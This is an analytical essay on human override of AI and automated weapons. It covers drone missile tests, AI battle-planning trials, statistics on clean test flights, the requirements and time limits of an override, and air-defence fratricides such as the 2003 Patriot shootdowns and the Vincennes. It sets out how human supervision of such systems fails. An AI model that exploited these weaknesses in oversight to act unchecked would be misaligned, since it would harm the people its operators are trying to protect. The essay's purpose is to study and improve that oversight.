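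*YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes an Anduril executive's description of the sequence. The company's software took in a track of the target, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired. The human therefore gave prior approval. The U.S. Air Force promised in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon stays with a human operator.

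In the same release, General Dale White said that the aircraft can carry out the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the operator picks the target and the software handles the steps that follow. Whether the operator picks the target depends on how wide the parameters are. An operator could define them as one particular track, to be attacked now, or as any hostile aircraft that enters a certain area in the next ten minutes. In the second case, the software would select the target. The July test, as Anduril described it, was close to the first case.

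General Atomics' YFQ-42A followed in November, when it launched a live AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay over the China Lake range in California. D'Urso (2026) reports in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* that the target was again digital. Earlier flights had checked, among other things, that the aircraft executed operator commands precisely, according to an Air Force description quoted by Rogoway (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*. But firing on command doesn't show that the aircraft will stop an attack when ordered to. To test the override, an operator would have to order an attack and then cancel it, at various points up to the moment of release and over both good and poor radio links.

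Turkey and Australia had already fired missiles from similar aircraft in December 2025, both at physical target drones. The Australian aircraft, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, hit a jet-powered target with an AIM-120 missile. In Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera*, a Boeing executive claims this as a first for an "autonomous aircraft", but an aircraft may fly autonomously while a person makes every decision to fire. A physical target is a harder test of the missile and the aircraft than a digital one, but it provides no further evidence about human control.

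The person in charge may soon have other work during the attack. In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed an uncrewed FQ-44, the production version of Anduril's aircraft, while both were in the air. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, describes the pilot as a "quarterback" who gave high-level directives. A ground operator watching one aircraft is much better placed to notice a mistake than a fighter pilot who is also trying to survive.

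### Machines and people writing battle plans

The Air Force's 2025 DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments concerned an earlier stage, in which staff work out which aircraft and weapons should deal with which threat. In these wargames, held in Las Vegas, software from several companies recommended plans and military staff worked on the same problems. The software only made recommendations, so nothing would have happened without a human decision.

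After the first experiment, an Air Force colonel said in MilitarySpot's *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) that machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time" and improve decisions. In the second experiment, in July, the machines took less than ten seconds to make a recommendation and were about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

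That is 300 solutions per problem, and checking all 6,000 within the hour would leave 0.6 seconds for each. One company's recommendations were valid only about 70% of the time. At that rate, about 1,800 of the 6,000 solutions would be invalid. The Air Force projected that one change to the algorithm would have raised the figure above 90%. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* drew attention to hallucinations, outputs that an AI presents as sound although they have no basis in fact. DefenseScoop quotes the officer in charge as saying that the software could rank its own recommendations. Ranking spares the staff from reading everything, but then they mostly see what the software has put at the top.

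DASH 3, in September, produced the most striking comparison. According to U.S. Air Force figures, the best AI tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, and the tools took under a minute. People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met that standard. Two details make the gap less impressive. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that the 97% belongs to the best of several tools, and that Air Force training does not typically cover a scenario like this one. Singling out the top scorer after the test also tends to overstate how good it is, since part of its lead may be luck.

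Even at face value, these numbers compare how well people and machines write plans. They don't measure how well people catch a machine's bad plans, which is what prior approval requires. Suppose a reviewer spots every one of the AI's bad plans and replaces it with a human plan that is viable 48% of the time. The share of viable plans rises from 97% to about 98.4%. If the reviewer instead replaces one plan in ten at random with a human plan of the same quality, the share falls to about 92%. On these figures, the loss from careless overruling is larger than the gain from perfect overruling. The calculation treats all bad plans as equally bad, though, and preventing one strike on friendly troops may justify many wasted sorties.

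### How much a run of clean flights can prove

Suppose that an AI fails on a fixed fraction p of flights, where a failure means that a person has to take over. If the flights are independent, the chance of n flights in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the luckier a clean run has to be. The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate at which the clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

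p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Flights without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | A test with that many flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | ARTUµ on the U-2 |
| 3 | 63% | Centaur on the Gripen E |
| 21 | 13% | AI agents on the X-62A |
| 59 | 5% | |
| 299 | 1% | |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | |

One clean flight rules out almost nothing. Twenty-one are much better, but an AI that needed rescuing on one flight in ten would still get through 21 flights without a takeover about 11% of the time. The bound is not an estimate, and the true rate for the X-62A may be far below 13%. Twenty-one flights just aren't enough to show it. (Nor does the bound mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 13%. That would depend on what one believed beforehand. Someone who started out thinking every failure rate equally likely would arrive at 78% after one clean flight and 12.7% after 21.)

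The bound also applies to takeovers rather than errors. If safety pilots notice only half of the errors that ought to make them take over, a 13% bound on takeovers becomes a bound of about 27% on those errors. The bound also depends on what counts as a trial. If all the X-62A's attempts at an infrared intercept succeeded, treating the 27 intercepts as independent trials gives a bound of about 10%, but treating the eight flights as the trials gives 31%. Intercepts on the same flight share the weather, the crew and the software, so the right figure is probably between the two.

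Changes to the software weaken the bound further. Kohler reports that the X-62A team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights. The formula assumes one program with one failure rate, but the team flew a series of versions. If the final version made only three of the flights, those three alone give a bound of 63%. The earlier flights are still some evidence, because much of the code presumably stayed the same and the changes were meant to improve it. But a change that removes one fault can introduce another that earlier flights could not have revealed.

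Scripts are a more serious problem, because no number of scripted flights makes up for a situation the testers left out. Suppose an AI never fails in scripted scenarios but fails half the time when an enemy does something outside the script. If a fifth of real missions involve such a surprise, the AI will fail on 10% of all missions. The testers could fly a thousand scripted missions and report an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, when the true rate is more than thirty times higher. Testers have good reasons to use scripts, above all because when two jets fly close together, each crew needs to know roughly what the other jet will do. Testers also start with the easy manoeuvres, as they did with the X-62A, so they usually fly the fewest tests in the hardest conditions.

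This arithmetic does not measure whether the override works. Testers can measure that only by making something go wrong on purpose. In a simulator, or in flight with plenty of space, they could have the AI begin a dangerous turn when the safety pilot does not expect it, and count how often the pilot disconnects the AI in time. If the pilot succeeded in all 59 trials, the same formula would put the upper bound on the rate of missed or late takeovers at 5%. Testers could learn more about the override from a month of such trials than from years of flights on which nobody used it.

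The crash of a General Atomics YFQ-42A shows how little a good flight record can guarantee. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. On 6 April 2026 one of the aircraft crashed shortly after take-off and was a total loss, though nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) says the autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The fault was in basic flight software, unrelated to targeting, yet almost eight months of flying had not led the company to correct it. The company changed the software, and flights resumed in May. When the YFQ-42A fired its missile in November, the corrected software had been flown for about six months.

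## What an override needs in order to work

To overrule an AI, a person has to notice the decision, have information that doesn't come from the AI, understand the situation in time, have the authority to act, and have a working control and data link to send the command. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report from the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists continuous awareness of the situation, enough time, and a communication link or physical controls as requirements. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which deals with AI in general, adds self-control and the intention to do the job properly. Without that intention, a supervisor may not step in even with perfect information and a working control.

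### From noticing to the command's arrival

Supervisors often miss a bad decision because they spend most of their time watching a system that is working properly. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) considers it unreasonable to expect them to be constantly vigilant. Reliable automation makes the problem worse, because supervisors who rarely see a failure are less likely to be ready for one.

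An alarm can help if it flags the decisions a human should check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that monitoring needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. Such a signal is hard to find for a program like ARTUµ, which learned to use a radar in simulation and might scan in a sensible order that no human operator would choose. If every unusual scan set off the alarm, the pilot would soon ignore it.

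The person also needs information to check the decision against. Suppose a screen shows a red symbol with the label "launcher, 94%". The officer knows only what the AI concluded and how confident it is. If the label is wrong, the officer will reject it only by luck. The camera image would help, but it may show the same decoy that fooled the AI. A radio report from a patrol that drove past the truck would help more, because it can be accurate even when the camera image is misleading.

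Extra sources can still mislead a crew that doesn't know which of them are working. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that friendly jets had appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown" and that the crew took them for anti-ship missiles. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that the sailors on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working. A display should therefore show which sensors and links have failed, as well as what the working ones have found.

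To understand the situation, operators must also understand the targeting system. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, argues that they need to know how the system makes its decisions and where its known weaknesses are. An operator who knows that the software tends to mistake fuel tankers for launchers can check those cases closely, instead of having to doubt every label or none. Simplifying the screen may not help. Many specialists quoted by Puscas think this only hides the complexity from the user.

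Formal authority to override an AI is of little use if people are penalised for using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding should not harm a person's career, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. An analyst whose unit counts targets processed per shift will feel that pressure each time they refuse an output. Gaube and colleagues also criticise arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. The U-2 flight came close to this, since Vudu was the pilot in command but had no final say over a radar that was supposed to help protect him.

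The command also has to reach the machine. A switch in the cockpit may be enough on a crewed aircraft, but a drone or missile depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam, so someone has to decide in advance what the machine does when the link fails. A radar does little harm if it carries on with its last instructions, but a weapon that does so may hit a target its operator is trying to spare. If the weapon stops instead, the enemy can protect its targets by jamming the link.

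The Department of Defense requires a weapon to end an engagement, or get more input from its operator, if it can't stay within the time, area and other limits that people intended. If its link to the operator is dead in that case, it can't get input, so it has to end the engagement. But a weapon that loses its link while still within those limits could apparently continue without breaking this rule. Stopping or handing control to a person can also be dangerous. The ICRC notes that an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and that a sudden switch from autopilot to manual control can be catastrophic if the pilot doesn't know what is happening.

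Small weaknesses compound because the person has to meet every requirement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person meets each of the five requirements 90% of the time, given that they have met the ones before it. They will then correct 0.9^5, or 59%, of the AI's errors. If a screen that shows only the AI's conclusion cuts the rate for the second requirement to 30%, the person will correct only 20% of the errors, even though the other four rates are still 90%.

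### The time condition

An override comes in time only if

noticing + judging + acting + transmission < time left before the action is irreversible

With a remote system, the picture has to reach the operator before a command can go back, and each trip through a geostationary satellite takes about a quarter of a second. People can add much longer delays, because the person who notices a mistake may not be at the controls. In the Gettysburg case, according to Air Force Times (2025), the carrier strike group's first sign that something was seriously wrong came when its lawyer saw friendly symbols on a supposed missile. A warning from the strike group would still have had to reach the cruiser's crew.

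The table compares three mistakes. The figures are invented, except that the time left in the last column comes from an actual attack.

| | Surveillance radar | Planned strike | Defence against a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's mistake | Stops scanning a road with a launcher on it | Proposes the wrong building | Takes a friendly aircraft for a missile |
| Irreversible when | The launcher reaches cover | The bomb leaves the aircraft | The gun fires |
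| Noticing | 60 seconds | 10 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Judging | 20 seconds | 30 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Acting and transmission | 5 seconds | 5 minutes | 1 second |
| Total time needed | 85 seconds | 45 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Time left | 4 minutes | 2 hours | About 5 seconds |

The radar operator has time to spare, and even a late correction is useful because the radar can still detect the next launcher. The operator doesn't need to control every scan. The ICRC distinguishes intervention in a specific function from intervention in the system's general goals, and for a radar, changing the goals will often be enough. The operator can tell the software to cover a particular road once a minute and leave the rest to it. Puscas describes studies in which operators of reconnaissance drones wanted to "fly the camera", pointing it where the mission needed it without also steering the aircraft.

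A planned strike leaves plenty of time for review, but staff may not use it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes officers in a recent conflict who approved a targeting system's outputs after checks as short as twenty seconds, which served mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. Having two hours before weapon release offers no protection if the officer spends only twenty seconds on the check and never sees why the system chose the target.

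In missile defence, even a good crew may have too little time to override a weapon. In January 2024, a Phalanx gun on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi missile about a mile from the ship. Such missiles likely travel at around 1,100 kilometres per hour (Tollast, 2024, *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*), so they cover the last mile in about five seconds. A crew that needed seven seconds to decide whether to stop the gun would have been too late.

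The crew has somewhat longer if it starts when the missile is detected. *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a description of the defences on US warships, puts the time from detecting an anti-ship missile to engaging it at less than a minute. The ICRC suggests designing weapons so that the operator always gets an alert and enough time to intervene before an attack. At the speed Tollast gives, the missile travels three kilometres in ten seconds, so to allow a ten-second pause and still fire when the missile is a mile away, the ship would have to give the alert at almost five kilometres. A ship that first detected the missile at three kilometres couldn't do this.

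Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* suggests that militaries may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed. That is reasonable for most attacks, because a target such as a building won't move while a person decides. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) adds that militaries have to weigh the time to intervene against the advantage of acting, which for a ship under fire may be survival.

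The Department of Defense sets a looser deadline than the one in the table. It defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This definition does not specify how much damage is acceptable, and it could allow an override between the first and second shots.

### When people add errors of their own

An override that arrives in time can still make the results worse, because people also overturn decisions that were right. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and f the share of its correct decisions that the person wrongly overturns. Then

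error with override = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers the AI's errors that the person leaves in place, and the second covers the good decisions that the person spoils. Without an override the error rate is simply e, so an override reduces error only if

e·c > (1 − e)·f

Suppose e is 5% and f is 2%. Out of 1,000 decisions, the AI gets 50 wrong and 950 right, and the person spoils 19 of the 950. If c is 60%, the person corrects 30 errors and leaves 20, so 39 decisions end up wrong and the error rate falls to 3.9%. If c is 20%, the person corrects 10 and leaves 40, so 59 end up wrong and the rate rises to 5.9%. The break-even point is a c of 38%. The person with five 90% hurdles had a c of roughly 60%, which fell to 20% once the screen showed only the AI's conclusion.

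A better AI makes the condition harder to meet. If e falls to 1% and f stays at 2%, then in every 1,000 decisions the person spoils about 20 good ones and has only 10 errors to correct, so even someone who caught every error would do more harm than good. If people pay less attention to a reliable system, c will also fall.

A supervisor also can't simply choose a high c and a low f. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the supervisor collects evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. Stepping in on weaker evidence catches more errors but also spoils more good decisions. Better evidence can raise c without raising f, which is a reason to buy a second sensor before paying for reminders that tell operators to stay alert.

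### When some errors cost more than others

The formula counts all errors equally, which is rarely right for weapons. Suppose all 1,000 decisions are the AI's decisions to attack, and the person can only cancel them. Each wrong decision the person doesn't cancel is then a wrongful attack, and each correct decision the person cancels is a missed attack on a proper target.

| Per 1,000 decisions | No override | Override, c = 60% | Override, c = 20% |
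|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful attacks | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Missed attacks | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Total errors | 50 | 39 | 59 |
| Cost if a wrongful attack counts 10 and a missed one 1 | 500 | 219 | 419 |
| Cost if a missed attack counts 10 and a wrongful one 1 | 50 | 210 | 230 |

The override is worth having even when the person catches only 20% of the AI's errors, as long as a wrongful attack counts more than 1.9 times as much as a missed one.

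With these weights, too much caution can also be better than too little. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), which discusses the EU's AI law, observes that overseers who overcorrect an AI may reduce risk more than those who undercorrect it. An officer who catches 60% of the bad attacks but also cancels 10% of the good ones would leave 20 wrongful attacks and 95 missed ones. That is more than twice as many errors as the AI makes alone, but the weighted total is 295, well below the 419 of the officer who catches only 20%. A commander may object to weights that favor losing 95 good attacks to prevent 30 wrongful ones.

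The last row of the table is closer to the case of a ship under missile attack, where one missed shot can kill much of the crew. In that row, even the better supervisor makes things worse. But the weights depend on the ship's location as well as the weapon. A crew has good reason to use the first set of weights in a busy strait with airliners overhead, and the second when under fire in empty ocean.

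For a surveillance radar, the two kinds of error often do about equal harm, since a minute spent on the wrong valley is lost whether the AI or the operator chose it. Total errors are then the right measure, and an operator with a c of 20% does more harm than good. So it could make sense to keep the override on a strike and remove it from a radar, even if neither the AI's error rates nor the operator's differ between the two.

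In practice a radar operator usually has more time, which should raise c, and errors are not always equally harmful. On the U-2, failing to search the sky could lead to the loss of the aircraft and its pilot, while searching it unnecessarily would take a few seconds away from looking for launchers. If the AI's errors were mostly neglected searches, and each did ten times as much harm as an unnecessary search, a pilot who caught only one in five of them should still have had the override.

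## How human supervisors have performed in air defence and in experiments

Crews of Patriot and of Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defence system, have supervised automated weapons since the 1980s, the longest record of people overseeing machines that can fire. The record is weighted towards failures, because shooting down the wrong aircraft leads to an official inquiry, while a crew's decision to check again and hold fire usually goes unrecorded. The inquiries can therefore help explain how supervision fails, but not how often it works.

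### The Tornado over Kuwait

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for ballistic missiles. Its display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at the battery. The object was a British Tornado descending towards its base. The battery sent it an electronic request for identification and got no answer, so the crew fired, killing both airmen.

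According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on identifying false alarms.

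Even a more sceptical crew would have had very little to check the symbol against. The battery's communications equipment was in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the two identification modes that might have recognised the Tornado. The other mode worked at the battery's end, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they had to cover the many types in service worldwide. The RAF board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

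The crew had the authority and a working control to hold fire, but all the information they had supported the computer's identification. The official findings differ on how much Patriot was to blame. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. The RAF's list is more useful for designing an override, because transponders will sometimes fail, and if a weapon treats an aircraft that doesn't respond as hostile, its crew must be able to find out more about it.

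### The F/A-18 over Iraq

On 2 April a US Navy F/A-18 was returning to its carrier when two Patriot batteries reported it to their command centre as an incoming Iraqi missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that Central Command concluded that operators at both batteries and the command centre had mistaken the jet for a missile. According to the part of the investigation quoted in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command centre had to launch an interceptor quickly and ordered the battery that appeared to be the target to "launch status". The shot killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

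Hawley, who worked on the Army's human-factors review of the shootdowns, gives a different account. The launchers had been kept on standby as a precaution since the Tornado incident. According to Hawley, the tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, took them off standby intending only to prepare for a shot. The officer did not know, or forgot under pressure, that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley also writes that there was no incoming missile, only a false track produced by electromagnetic interference. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

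Central Command's summary suggests that a person decided to fire based on a wrong label, while Hawley's account suggests that nobody meant to order the shot. Hawley's account is more convincing on the mechanism because it explains why the batteries misidentified the jet, which the summary does not. If he is right, the safeguard added after the Tornado was shot down failed the first time it was needed.

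The crew's only remaining power after launch was to abort. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so, because it judged that there was enough evidence by then to end the engagement. Hawley considers this hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew knew they were shooting at anything other than a ballistic missile, and people rarely abort a shot they believe in. The agreement between two batteries and a command centre must also have looked like confirmation, although the command centre was relying on information from the batteries.

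### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

Patriot did very well against its intended targets in the same war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that over 30 days Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period.

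These figures help explain why the crews' trust was both understandable and dangerous. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. The rate per radar observation was lower still, since the board estimates that Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. But Hawley counts only eleven engagements, so nearly a fifth of them were against friendly aircraft. Enemy missiles were so rare that even a tiny rate of misclassification produced a large share of false targets. A crew that expects a heavy missile attack has good reason to believe the symbol on its screen, but much less reason when there are more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to a heavy missile attack, which did not occur.

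The Air Force first responded to the F/A-18 shootdown by barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the specific engagement. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for this, so the rule largely took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles at the areas Patriot was defending. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

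The Army later added oversight to the chain of command for engagements, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry asked for an identification check with a control authority after every take-off, and for a cockpit warning that covers every type of transponder failure. These modest changes would have given the Patriot crew better evidence, which it could not have obtained by being more vigilant at the console.

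There is less evidence that the crews themselves became better at catching errors. Hawley writes that the Army did not lengthen training substantially and that soldiers still left the job before they became truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 kept happening in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when testers departed from the script.

### Was it the crews or the software?

Hawley was not surprised by the shootdowns. He had written a paper on automation in air defence in 1992, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that it had predicted everything that happened. The paper drew partly on research into how badly people monitor reliable machines. A general at the Army's air-defence school described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army had nonetheless reduced its crews'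 experience and training after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War.

Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if its controls allow human intervention. He also calls accidents like those of 2003 "normal accidents", sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that a complex system's characteristics make inevitable.

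In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding disputes this kind of explanation and attributes military accidents, including the 2003 shootdowns, to the way armed forces buy and develop software. One of his examples is an earlier Patriot failure, in which the system tracked missiles less precisely after running for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but did not treat it as urgent because they assumed that no crew would run the computer for so long. Ding argues that better contact between users and contractors would have prevented the failure.

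Ding has a strong case on the Tornado. The broad missile criteria were a choice that somebody could have corrected before the war, and tighter ones might have spared the crew the decision. The F/A-18 fits Hawley's explanation better, because the fatal step was a misunderstanding between people about what their system would do next. Fixing the software means supervisors have to intervene less often, but it doesn't prepare them better for the errors that remain.

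### The airliner and the Vincennes

The crew of the US cruiser Vincennes had a larger part in the decision to fire than Patriot operators did, but on 3 July 1988 they still shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. An operator picked up a military identification code and announced that the airliner was an F-14 fighter. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) calls it plausible that the code came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had to move his equipment's interrogation area by hand to follow a target, and may have left it on the airfield. The code never appeared again, and one officer suggested that the aircraft might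 be a commercial flight, but the crew continued to identify it as an F-14.

Then a sailor began reporting that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed towards the ship. The ship's recordings show that the aircraft was climbing. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote in his review that the sailor could not have been reading from his display, which would have shown the opposite. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which someone convinced that an attack is under way rejects or misperceives whatever doesn't fit. The senior air-defence officer passed the reports on without checking the screen in front of him. He testified that he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

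The captain, William Rogers, had set his own display to show the gunboats and relied on what this officer told him. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Rogers knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, and Crist estimated that Rogers had less than one minute to decide.

Reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it unlikely that this report alone was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered any warnings and was already close enough to attack. The Chairman's point is reasonable as an account of what Rogers knew, but a correct report that the aircraft was climbing would at least have given someone a reason to question the F-14 label.

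The official investigation found that the sensor data were accurate, but the Chairman wrote that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this was still a matter for human judgment. The crew misread or ignored the data, but they did not overrule a correct identification by Aegis, and it had made no decision to fire that anyone could override. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from a Georgetown University research centre, describes Aegis as having identified the airliner as civilian, which the investigation doesn't support.

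The design of the displays made this easier. After visiting a mock-up of the ship's control room, the Chairman thought that a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. He recommended looking into whether the large screens watched by the captain and his main assistants could show if an aircraft was ascending or descending. Several people could then have seen the altitude trend at once, instead of relying on one sailor shouting over a radio circuit.

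### Two services with different habits

CSET uses these cases to compare how the Army and the Navy treat similar machines. Aegis has automatic modes much like Patriot's. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and Patriot training emphasised rote drills. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that identification equipment might be faulty.

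CSET also reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the shot at a misidentified track. Prior approval didn't prevent these shots because the person approving had learned to trust the system's label. This is probably the most useful finding in the comparison, since people often propose prior approval as the remedy for a weak override.

The comparison is a poor guide to which service has the better approach, because it rests on a handful of disasters in different wars and nobody has counted how often each service's crews correctly stopped an engagement. Soon after CSET published its report, the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, mistook an American F/A-18 for a missile. This was almost the same mistake as the one made with Patriot in 2003, and the Navy's more sceptical habits had not prevented it. The 1991 manual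 warned sailors about faulty equipment, but it also told them to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the contact did not answer correctly.

In their study of air defence systems, Bode and Watts argue that automation has left operators with a smaller but harder job, and that governments have gradually come to accept this reduced role as adequate human control. The accidents fit the first half of the argument well. In the Tornado case, the air defence crew's only contribution was a one-minute judgment for which they had neither the information nor the practice. The accidents can't show whether governments have lowered their standards as a result, because that is a question about policy.

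### People with an adviser that guesses

Experiments can measure things that inquiries can't, such as how often people resist bad advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 people play a simulated drone mission alongside a humanoid robot. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its opinion, the participants could change their answer, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

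The robot's opinions were random, which the participants did not know. The robot told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. They were right 72.1% of the time before hearing from it. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference to these reversals.

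If people's first answers were also 72.1% right in the rounds where the robot disagreed, then out of every 100 disagreements, about 72 first answers were right and people abandoned 38 of them. The other 28 were wrong, and people corrected 20. So they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They were poor at judging when to follow the robot, though they didn't follow it blindly.

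Counting the rounds in which the robot agreed, final accuracy was about 63%. The participants would have scored 72% by ignoring the robot, and the robot alone would have scored 50%. This seems to be evidence both against giving people an AI adviser and for keeping a person over a bad AI. In terms of the error formula, the participants corrected about 34% of the robot's errors and spoiled about 9% of its correct answers. At those rates, human override raises accuracy when the machine is wrong half the time, but would lower it from 95% to about 88% if the machine were wrong 5% of the time.

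The experiment probably overstates how credulous trained crews would be. Participants were only 55% confident in their first answers on average, never found out who had been right, and worked with a robot that supposedly analysed images. Following the robot would have been sensible for anyone who assumed it was right 80% of the time. Holbrook and colleagues also state that their task does not model how the military identifies targets. The lack of feedback is quite realistic, though, since staff who approve a strike may not learn for a long time, if ever, whether they were right about who was there.

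*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

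Holbrook's participants are an exception to this pattern because they were more accurate than the robot but still lost accuracy by listening to it. The lack of feedback is a likely reason, since they could not learn from the task that the robot was guessing. The average is a reason for militaries not to assume that a person working with an accurate AI will be more accurate than the AI alone. It is weaker evidence on whether to keep the person, because it does not give wrongful attacks more weight than missed ones.

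### Nine countries and West Point

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), used a task closer to air defence. They surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. They then heard from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the AI or analyst as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

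In a survey of 9,000 people, automation bias varied with knowledge of AI. People with the least background were somewhat averse to the AI. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with more. A short introduction to AI could therefore make an operator more likely to over-rely on it. However, only 25 participants answered both of the survey's questions on AI knowledge correctly, so the results are weak evidence about real experts.

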